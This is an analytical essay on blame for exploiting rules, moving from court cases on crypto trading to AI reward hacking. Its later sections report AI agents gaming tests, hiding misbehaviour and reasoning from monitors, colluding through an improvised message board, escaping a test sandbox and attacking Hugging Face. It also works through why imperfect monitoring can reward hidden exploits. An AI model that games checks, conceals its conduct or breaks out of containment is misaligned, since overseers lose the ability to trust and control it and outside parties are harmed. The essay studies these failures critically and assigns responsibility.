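Another of her reasons, that the zeros could not have deceived the relay because it never checked those fields, is harder to accept as a guide to blame. By that reasoning, a program becomes harder to lie to when it checks less. A haulier who writes "park litter" on a delivery note has lied even if the clerk is too lazy to look, because the clerk could have read the note and believed it. The relay could not believe anything, but the brothers still entered false data to get information they knew they weren't supposed to have.

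Judge Clarke said the question before her was not whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, and she accepted that they might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design. BTC-Echo reports that she also found they had disguised their plans, which suggests they knew they were doing wrong. The closest comparison is Phil Ivey and his turned cards, though he lost only a civil claim and did not face prison. The brothers seem blameworthy in about the same way as Ivey, but for a much larger sum. Few people will feel very sorry for their victims, who were trying to take advantage of ordinary buyers at the time.

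### Quoine and the price of ether

When a person tricks a machine, judges can look at what that person knew, but where to look for knowledge is less obvious when two machines trade with each other. The leading decision on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place many of the offers there. In April 2017 it changed some passwords without updating that program, which stopped making offers. With few offers left, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral. The software then automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was available.

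A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the 12 or so it would have received at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine had also posted a statement online allowing it to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but it hadn't properly told its customers, so the statement was not part of their contract. Quoine therefore relied on the law of mistake, which had let the sellers of the Argentine hare skins escape a bad bargain because the buyers knew the price was wrong. According to Kingsley Napley, the two customers told the trial court that they had believed the platform had safeguards against such trades. The court accepted that they had been mistaken. But B2C2's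 program had no beliefs about the price, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until later.

The judges decided to examine the knowledge of the person who wrote the program, B2C2's owner Maxime Boonen. Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd* explains that in June 2016 he had included "deep prices", very favourable to B2C2, to cover its risks in uncertain markets. The program used them when it could not get normal market data.

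Under the court's test, B2C2 would lose if Boonen knew, or perhaps should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had looked only at what Boonen thought when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the trade, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. This closes a gap, because the earlier test would have ignored what Boonen learned later, even if he had heard that evening that Quoine's prices had failed and left his program running to see what it could get.

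There was no evidence of anything like that. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the trade.

Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades as they happened. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so in his view B2C2 should not have kept the bitcoin. Otherwise a firm could profit from obvious errors as long as none of its staff were watching the trades.

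The majority's test is better for deciding whether Boonen was to blame, because it depends on what he knew and intended. Lord Mance's test is attractive for deciding who should keep the money, since returning a windfall is not a punishment. But Quoine was poorly placed to benefit from that test, because it had caused the failure and had promised that trades were final.

The majority's test works because these programs were deterministic, meaning they always responded to the same input in the same way. Boonen had chosen the 10-bitcoin price himself. It is less clear whose knowledge matters when a system has learned an exploit that its programmers never chose.

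### Where "code is law" holds and where it fails

None of these courts accepted that code is law. B2C2 won because of Quoine's written terms and what Boonen knew. Eisenberg and the brothers won on wire fraud because the crime requires a false statement. Small changes in the facts could have produced different results under the same law. If Mango had made its users agree to repay their loans, someone who borrowed without intending to repay might well have been lying.

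The slogan is most convincing when everyone who might lose money has agreed to treat the program as the whole bargain and can read it. Two sandwich bots trying to outwit each other come close to this, as do Barbados and Grenada when each tried to exploit the same rule about extra time. Even then, using a system with no terms shows only that someone accepted a risk. A person who walks home through a rough part of town accepts a risk too, but he hasn't agreed to be robbed. Judge Clarke remarked that no trader who places a transaction in the public queue would consent to a sandwich attack. She was explaining why the bait was not a promise, but her remark is also a good reply to the claim that using Ethereum means consenting to whatever happens there.

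The DAO's investors had agreed to much more, at least on paper. But most of them could not have found the withdrawal flaw by reading the code, and one of the founders had just told them their money was safe. The people who told them that only the code counted had also told them in plain English that they were joining an investment fund. Everybody, including the attacker, knew what the withdrawal function was for.

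An agreement also can't bind people who never made it, such as the traders who bought MNGO on other exchanges. If the city put its bounty into a smart contract and announced that every payment was final, it would have a poor case for reclaiming the money from a haulier who emptied private bins. But the residents never accepted those terms, so they could still blame both him and the city.

Suppose instead that the city's program has the same flaw as The DAO. The haulier brings one load of 400 kg, worth 800 euros, and gets the program to pay him a hundred times before it records the load as paid. He again has 80,000 euros, but this is much closer to driving the same rubbish out of the back gate and in again at the front. Nobody could honestly think that the city had offered to buy one load a hundred times, even if the program contained the only written terms.

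The city could prevent most of these arguments by publishing a page of ordinary terms alongside the program, saying what the bounty is for and that the city may reclaim money paid for anything else. It would have to make sure people saw the page before they delivered anything, a kind of notice that Quoine failed to give.

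## Judging an AI system as the exploiter

Maxime Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so the judges in Quoine's case could ask what he knew. Suppose the city replaces its bounty with a collecting robot, which engineers train by awarding it a point for every kilogram it brings to the depot. After thousands of attempts, the robot learns to empty household bins, which are heavier than anything in the parks. No engineer chose that exploit or even thought of it, so some people will want to blame the robot.

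Porter and colleagues are probably right to assume that AI systems can't be morally responsible, but newer systems come closer to meeting some of the conditions for blame than the boat in the lagoon did.

### Acting for reasons

The boat's circling had a cause, but the program steering it hardly had a reason to circle, since it had no notion of a race. Many newer systems are language models working as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go. They often write out their reasoning first, in notes called a chain of thought.

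*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces notes that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one, a model works out that the tests only call the main program and check what it returns, so the program could report success without doing the work. The note ends "Let's hack." People reason similarly when they choose a means to an end. A philosopher who thinks that acting for reasons just means following such patterns could count the model as acting for a reason. One who thinks that a reason has to matter to somebody would disagree, since nobody has shown that a failed test matters to the model.

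Blame also requires some grasp of moral reasons, such as a user's claim to honest work. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, on the model o3. Extra training gave o3 assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grading program would reward, and this tendency grew over the course of its original training. It responded to reasons, but mostly to reasons for scoring well rather than moral ones.

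### What systems seem to know

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied how leading models game tasks. It gave them automatically scored programming and AI research tasks and examined how they got their scores. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned that. Models could explain why such methods were undesirable, and when METR asked whether the methods were consistent with the user's goals, the models said they were not.

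A year later, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

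METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, so some of these cases were breaches rather than loopholes. METR also reported that Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had told METR about attempts to instruct another copy of a model to hide evidence. Buell would treat such concealment by a person as a badge of guilt. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its own safety report on GPT-5.6, as Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

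In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) designed tasks with an optional shortcut. In one, an agent must write a program to predict results for, say, a set of devices. Each device has a quirk that the other data don't reveal, but the same devices appear in the practice data and the public test, so a program can look up a device's past results instead of learning a general pattern. A program that does this will do well on the public test but badly on devices it has never seen.

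Seven agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs across three kinds of task. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated devices but 16.3% for one with no pattern to find, where an honest agent could do no better than guess. Another AI model looked for signs of awareness in the runs that both of the study's AI judges had classed as gaming. It found them in all of these runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 88.4% by DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about half by Kimi K2.5.

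Tests that plant loopholes as bait naturally produce high rates of gaming. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) cites METR's finding that GPT-5 gamed more ordinary tasks in only 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%).

### Why a confession proves little

The awareness figures are weaker grounds for blame than they seem. DeepSeek's notes described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its gaming runs and included explicit doubts about its validity in only 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. Noticing that devices repeat is very different from recognising that using the repetition defeats the purpose of the test. The word "hack" is also ambiguous, because programmers often use it for any quick fix.

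*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that models game tasks deliberately, partly because a model that has used an exploit once in a run almost always uses it again. This repetition is good evidence that the exploit was no accident, but it doesn't show that the model knew it was gaming the task. The boat also kept returning to the same three targets, and nobody thinks it knew it was spoiling a race.

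What a model says afterwards is even weaker evidence. Language models learn from human writing, much of which condemns cheating, so a model can give the right answer about cheating whether or not that answer influenced its work. The question may also raise a consideration that played no part in the task. When a haulier admits that he knew what the bounty was for, we assume that this knowledge could guide his actions. We would need proof of a similar link between what a model can say and what controls its actions.

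Notes a model writes during a task are better evidence, at least of how an exploit came about. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect that it had done so. Such notes may therefore document the copying of hidden answers well, but they can't show whether anything in the model corresponds to a guilty conscience.

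### Whether it could have done otherwise

If control means recognising reasons and acting on them, researchers can test part of it by giving an AI system a reason not to game a task and checking whether its behaviour changes. METR did this in its 2025 study, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the instructions | Attempts that gamed the task |
|---|---:|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
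| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 attempts per wording. With so few attempts, chance could explain many of the differences. Still, a person who kept cheating this often after hearing about the Alzheimer's research would seem either callous or unable to understand the request.

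Prasad and colleagues ran a larger test. In half of their runs, they told the agent only to get the best score. An agent that looked up the devices arguably followed those instructions. In the other half, they warned the agent against shortcuts, including the use of overlapping devices. The gaming rate was 60.2% without the warning and 54.0% with it. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. Four of the seven models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek gamed slightly more often with the warning.

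GPT-5.4 therefore shows some sensitivity to a reason not to game the task. But the same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes left it alone in tasks with an identical structure, and this variation alone doesn't show that it controlled what it did. A coin can also land either way without controlling the result. We blame a person who ignores a warning because we think he could have heeded it, and nobody has yet shown that the models had a comparable ability and failed to use it.

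### When the rule-maker permits the exploit

The haulier would bear little blame if the council had given permission. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published research that found permission also changed what a model learned from using an exploit.

Researchers gave a model hints for gaming programming tasks and then trained it on those tasks. As Rogero recounts, learning to game the tasks greatly increased other misconduct, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex work. The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that gaming was acceptable. The model still learned the exploits, but it did not become deceptive or destructive in the same way.

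Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the comparison with fewer tasks and a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. They then measured misconduct in scenarios that included a chance to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Compared with models that had never learned to game the tests, those that had learned to do so without permission behaved worse, and those that had learned with permission scored about the same.

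A depot clerk might ask an apprentice haulier to bring in rubbish from private bins to test the depot's checks, while another apprentice does it behind the clerk's back and gets paid. Both practise the same trick, but the first is also practising following instructions while the second is practising cheating without getting caught. Training may similarly teach a model different lessons depending on whether it was asked to exploit a loophole, because human writing often describes cheats as people who also lie and harm others. The model could learn this association without having a conscience.

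Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model that gaming was acceptable before training it on the tasks, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented exploits as a helpful way to find flaws. The model's answers then favored gaming, even when other people argued against it. But after it learned to game the tests, its misconduct scores (higher is worse) ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor permission. The model's statements about gaming were therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from gaming, which is another reason to distrust a model's confessions and claims of innocence.

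These results come from one model and only four or five training runs of each kind. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute found no clear benefit from permission in their replication, though they said their results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion. In training where a model instead learns by copying examples, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that asking for the unwanted behaviour made a model less likely to learn it at all. Anthropic has reported that longer training sometimes weakens this effect.

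A developer's permission to exploit a loophole affects blame, whatever its effect on what the model learns. A developer who tells a model to game a test can't complain when it does. But someone who later uses the model for real work has given no such permission, so the developer's instructions don't make it acceptable for the model to deceive that user.

### An exploiter whose motives somebody else chose

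The haulier already wanted money when he saw the council's poster. The robot favoured heavy rubbish only after the city's engineers rewarded it by the kilogram, so in its case the rule-maker also shaped the exploiter's motives. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person could be to blame for acting on motives that someone else had shaped.

Derk Pereboom imagines four versions of a case in which a man called Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning as he makes the decision. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing gave him the same character. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Plum meets the usual conditions for control in every version, since he reasons about what to do and acts on his own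 desires. Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible in the first version and that no difference between one version and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that nobody deserves blame if earlier causes determine what we do.

In an example from Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg because she knows it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and decides for himself. If Diana's plan means he isn't responsible for the act, it is hard to see why he would be responsible if the same egg had formed by chance. Mele sets out this argument without endorsing its conclusion.

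Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. We normally think an ordinary selfish man can be to blame, so if the four cases are alike, perhaps Plum is to blame in all of them. John Martin Fischer similarly doubts that Diana's intentions thirty years earlier can excuse Ernie, who has the same abilities as anyone else. Other philosophers look for a difference between the cases. In another of Mele's examples, brainwashers replace a woman's values overnight. She seems less responsible than a woman who developed the same values over many years, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to examine and revise her values.

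The robot's history doesn't fit either example neatly. Its first training is more like Ernie's creation than like brainwashing, because it had no earlier values to override. Retraining a finished model is closer to brainwashing. Unlike Diana, who intended what Ernie did, the city's engineers wanted clean parks. They resemble a careless parent who gives a child sweets for every full bag of rubbish and never asks where it came from.

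McKenna and Fischer seem right that someone else's influence isn't automatically an excuse. But their replies support blaming the robot only if it already has the abilities of an ordinary adult, and the evidence for that is poor. Even if it had those abilities, the city would have little standing to criticise it for wanting what the city had trained it to want, though the residents could still criticise it.

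### Whether anyone is left to blame

If the robot isn't to blame and nobody could have predicted what it would learn, perhaps nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004, arguing that the maker of a learning machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As a weapon becomes more independent, it seems less fair to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it out for what it does. Blaming the weapon wouldn't help either, because Sparrow could not see how anyone could punish it. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since the people they wrongfully kill are owed someone who can answer for their deaths.

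Rao replies in the prize essay *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection* that developers can be to blame even if they didn't predict exactly how a machine would fail, as long as they knew about the general type of failure and didn't test for it carefully enough. That leaves some accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but the same is true of guns, which sometimes misfire. Rao's argument works well for the robot, because gaming a reward is one of the best-known failures in the field, but less well for a system that fails in a way no researcher has described.

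Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap. He thinks people who see one define responsibility too narrowly. He argues that we can ask humans to explain a harm, we can correct or sanction the system that caused it, and we can change our practices as technology changes. This shows that we could respond in several ways after the robot emptied the bins, but not that anyone deserved blame, which was what worried Sparrow.

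Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be bad even if it existed, and finds the usual answers unconvincing. We already accept that nobody is to blame for some terrible events, such as earthquakes. If a machine causes far fewer deaths than the people it would replace, it would be strange to keep the people just because we could blame them for the deaths they cause. His argument is persuasive as long as nobody can create a gap on purpose. That isn't a concern with earthquakes, but a company that could avoid blame by making its systems harder to predict would have a reason to do so.

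John Danaher is more concerned with what people want after a harm. In 2016 he argued that robots would create a retribution gap, where people want someone to punish, but a robot isn't a suitable target and its makers may have done nothing to deserve it. He warned that the public might then pick a scapegoat. An obvious candidate would be the junior technician who was on duty when the robot emptied the bins.

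Maximilian Kiener proposes that people can partly fill a gap in responsibility by choosing to answer for the harm, before or after it happens, much as a promise creates an obligation. He rejects an earlier suggestion that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Under his proposal, a councillor who told residents, "I will answer for this robot," would owe them an explanation and perhaps an apology, even if she had done nothing wrong. This seems more honest than pretending that she was careless, but it depends on someone volunteering.

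### Legal persons without minds

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that societies could hold some AI systems directly accountable. It treats personhood as a set of rights and duties that communities can assign separately, rather than as something that depends on consciousness. A system might make contracts and face sanctions without the right to vote.

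Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own computers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or stop its software. They compare this to maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for damage, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious.

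Holding an AI agent itself liable is a sensible answer to who pays, at least if the agent has any money. It's much less useful when the agent has an owner. In 2017 Joanna Bryson and two co-authors warned that people could use legal personhood for machines to shield themselves from liability. A city, for example, could register its robot as a person with 500 euros in its account and tell residents to sue the robot. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

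Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how an AI system behaves without treating it as a person. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. Courts would then trace all three back to the people who developed, adapted or used the system. In one of their examples, a user asks only for a report on market trends, but the system creates other agents that copy protected material, and those agents can't be defendants.

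This could help a court reconstruct what happened, but the court would need to be careful with the stand-in for intent. The robot pursued household bins very effectively, though no one at the city intended it to. A court can infer little about whether developers wanted an exploit from evidence that their system was good at finding it.

### What blaming a system could accomplish

Blaming people can make them explain themselves, apologise and behave better, and it can warn others. An AI agent can write a good apology, but this may not change how it behaves on its next task. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. Gaming occurred in 40 of 71 runs with this request and 35 of 63 without it, or about 56% either way.

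Developers can change a system more reliably by retraining it, which is closer to repairing it than to blaming it. Retraining can also backfire if it punishes only detected gaming. Suppose an honest failure earns 0 points, a successful exploit earns 1, and one caught by a monitor loses 2. If the monitor catches 60% of exploits, an exploit is worth an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8 points, so training discourages it. But if a model writes misleading notes and the monitor catches only 20%, an exploit is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, so training favours hidden exploits over honest failure.

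Researchers have seen models disguise their reasoning while continuing to game the task. Rogero reports that including monitors of a model's reasoning in its training can lead to this. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it.

Some people believe that punishment should also make wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. Deleting the robot's software would serve that purpose only if the robot could suffer or lose something it cared about. If it could, the city would also have to ask whether it was fair to train the robot to collect heavy rubbish and then destroy it for doing so. Otherwise, deletion might still be a good way to protect the bins, but residents who wanted someone to answer for the mess would have to hold the council responsible.

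## Judging AI developers as rule-makers

The city's engineers decided to reward the robot by the kilogram, which makes them rule-makers, as the council was when it wrote the poster, even though they never told the robot to empty household bins. Their job was harder than the council's in one respect, because a robot in training makes thousands of attempts and can find gaps that many hauliers would never notice or decide to use. Exploiting a gap that human collectors might leave unused for years could become the robot's main habit within a week.

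### What a careful developer can foresee

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 stories of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some of the surprises were welcome. The Go program AlphaGo won with the help of a move so strange that some players thought its operator had made a mistake. Other systems gamed their rewards.

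These stories are evidence for both sides when a developer is accused of carelessness. Experts failed to predict the particular exploits, so missing one is weak evidence that a developer didn't try. But Dharna and colleagues also call such behaviour commonplace, and say that systems trained by reinforcement learning are exceptionally prone to it. A developer can therefore expect a new reward to have some exploitable flaw, even without knowing which. The stories don't show how often rewards fail, because people don't submit anecdotes about rewards that worked. But a careful developer would look for such flaws even if only one reward in ten had them.

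OpenAI could hardly plead ignorance of the problem, because it published the story of the circling boat in 2016. In its technical report on the 2026 intrusion into the company Hugging Face, OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that affects all the leading language models, and cites its own work from a decade earlier.

Rule-makers can fail to write down even an obvious requirement. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to speed up a program for storing values and returning them on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. The test values were predictable, so the program could recreate them without storing anything. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't written down that the program must store the values, a requirement few people would think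 to state.

Courts have long distinguished between the kind of harm someone should expect and the way it comes about. In Hughes v Lord Advocate, a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, Post Office workers left a manhole open under a tent surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The Post Office was still liable, because its workers should have guarded against a child burning himself on a lamp.

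In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite this case and apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They argue that a company can't defend itself by saying its agent was unpredictable, because published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions, so the company should have foreseen that its own agent might behave unpredictably.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. Every accident was foreseeable if the description is only "the robot did something bad", but none was if it has to include the street and the bin. A fair description is that the robot collected rubbish the city didn't want, which the engineers should have expected from a reward that counts only weight. It is harder to say whether they should have foreseen that it would pull up drain covers, which are also heavy, and injure a cyclist.

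### Testing, monitoring, stopping and repairing

Developers can expect systems to game a reward but can't know how, so much of the care they owe comes after they write it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that written requirements match what people want, partly because people often discover what they want only when a system gets it wrong. They recommend that developers keep collecting evidence from real use and revising the requirements and tests.

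A careful developer tests a reward first but continues to distrust it after it passes, because tests can miss rare exploits. Suppose the engineers run the robot 300 times and it never touches a private bin. Even if it raided private bins in 1% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no raids in 300 runs. The engineers therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 300 raids over the next 30,000 runs. The rate may also rise if training continues, because each raid earns points.

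The engineers should also check that the robot can do each task honestly. If they send it to a park that volunteers cleaned that morning, it can only fail or cheat.

Monitoring can catch what the tests missed, but it needs information that the reward doesn't use, such as a map of where each load came from. If the engineers watch only the number of kilograms, they will mistake the raids for progress.

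Anyone who sees an alarm must also be able to stop the robot without first proving that something is wrong. An unnecessary pause would lose the city an afternoon's collecting, but wrongly letting the robot continue could leave a whole street of bins ransacked.

Repairing a learning system means changing the reward and undoing what the system learned from the old one. If the engineers only put a fence around the bins, the robot may learn to climb it.

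### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, was responsible for most of the intrusion. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face to try to improve their scores. They broke rules rather than exploiting a loophole, but they did so to satisfy the letter of the scoring rule.

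METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board on a server meant to supply them with software packages, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI's report gives dates for what its staff learned and did.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What OpenAI did |
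|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the server | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
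| 6–7 July | The rebuilt server was running with the known routes blocked | Resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | One more copy from the research model's family was still running | Shut down the whole family in stages |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, after the first four entries. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

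No outside investigator has published a check of OpenAI's account of these decisions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but its handling of the incident was outside their remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. It is most believable where it makes the company look bad, which it does fairly often.

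### Which decisions deserve blame

The team that saw forbidden internet access in May might not have realised how serious it was. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. This helps explain the failure but does less to excuse it, because a company that gives agents tools and trains them to work together should make sure that reports of strange behaviour reach someone who can interpret them.

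On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were using the server to move around the network. They may not have known that agents had taken administrator control of it the day before. OpenAI doesn't say why the staff let the run continue. But stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because METR traces it to evaluations that OpenAI launched from 7 July.

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is therefore harder to defend, because by then its responders knew that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI's best defence is that it had blocked the routes it knew about, and that the agents escaped through a different flaw that nobody had discovered. But as in the Hughes case, only the way the escape happened was new. Agents had just escaped through the package server, and by 8 July they had done so again.

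OpenAI had also repaired the server without undoing what the research model had learned about getting around restrictions. It had trained the model while the earlier message board and internet access existed. On 8 July, agents running that model found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server.

The tasks contributed to the problem. METR says that agents usually started looking for ways to cheat after receiving a task that was impossible by mistake. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. OpenAI could have set aside the unsolved tasks until someone had checked them. It couldn't simply have deleted them, because some may have been very hard rather than impossible,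 and a company needs hard tasks to find out what its best model can do.

OpenAI also discovered that it had been rewarding this kind of behaviour in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI searched its records after the incident and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to it. Its report points out that users often want an agent to find a shortcut, so it is hard to decide what to punish. That is a reasonable excuse for some of the bad rewards, but copying an answer that the task was designed to hide is clearly cheating.

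OpenAI's most damaging admission concerns monitoring. It says the system it now uses to check agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own estimate, and it was easier to make once the company knew what to look for. But OpenAI already had the necessary tool and was using it to monitor the reasoning of its internal coding agents, while paying less attention to research tests.

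OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may well have surprised OpenAI, but it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and its staff had seen the messages since May. Under the Hand formula, the burden of pausing the tests for longer would have to be very high to justify resuming them so soon.

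On this evidence, OpenAI deserves more blame for resuming the tests than for any single flaw in the tasks or rewards. Most of the blame for the June run continuing should go to whoever decided how on-call staff should respond to such an alert, though the staff themselves would be easy to scapegoat. OpenAI has since changed the default, and its teams should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

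### The argument over "rogue" agents

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing the agents as rogue, autonomous or misaligned. In their view, an agent's actions result from human decisions about its goals and limits, so the incident was an ordinary failure of safeguards. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it.

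They support this with a list of decisions over 64 days, but the entry for 27 June contains a significant error. It describes roughly 1,200 agents using the message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, which makes the decision to continue look reckless. METR counted those messages between 8 and 13 July, on a board that didn't exist in June. The 64 days also run until 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model. OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, which was still 55 days after the first warning.

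Nguyen and colleagues are right that "rogue" makes it sound as if nobody could have done anything. But they go too far in treating the agents' actions as simply the result of human decisions, since nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. Investigators have to study how the agents behaved to find out what the developers should have expected. The agents' tendency to look for ways to cheat when given impossible tasks is some of the best evidence against OpenAI.

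In its summary of the incident, OpenAI says the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But the law professor Gabriel Weil says in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the models pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, a top score, by unlawful means. He draws an analogy to a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival.

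OpenAI says the agents were trying to get solutions to their tasks from Hugging Face, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. On either account they were trying to get a better score, so they were much more like the bouncer at the door.

### Weil's case for strict liability

The comparison with bouncers doesn't yet help a victim in court. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise, the company would have been liable even if it had hired and trained him carefully. But Weil explains that the law doesn't treat an AI system as an employee, or as a person who can break a legal duty. So Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent.

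Weil expects negligence to be difficult to prove. Nobody has settled what reasonable care requires when a company tests a leading model, and the company has most of the evidence. OpenAI had also taken precautions that were not obviously careless, including training its models to avoid such conduct and isolating the test environment. Weil wants courts to hold developers strictly liable, as they do people who blast with explosives or keep wild animals. If a tiger escapes and bites someone, its owner must pay damages even if the cage was well built.

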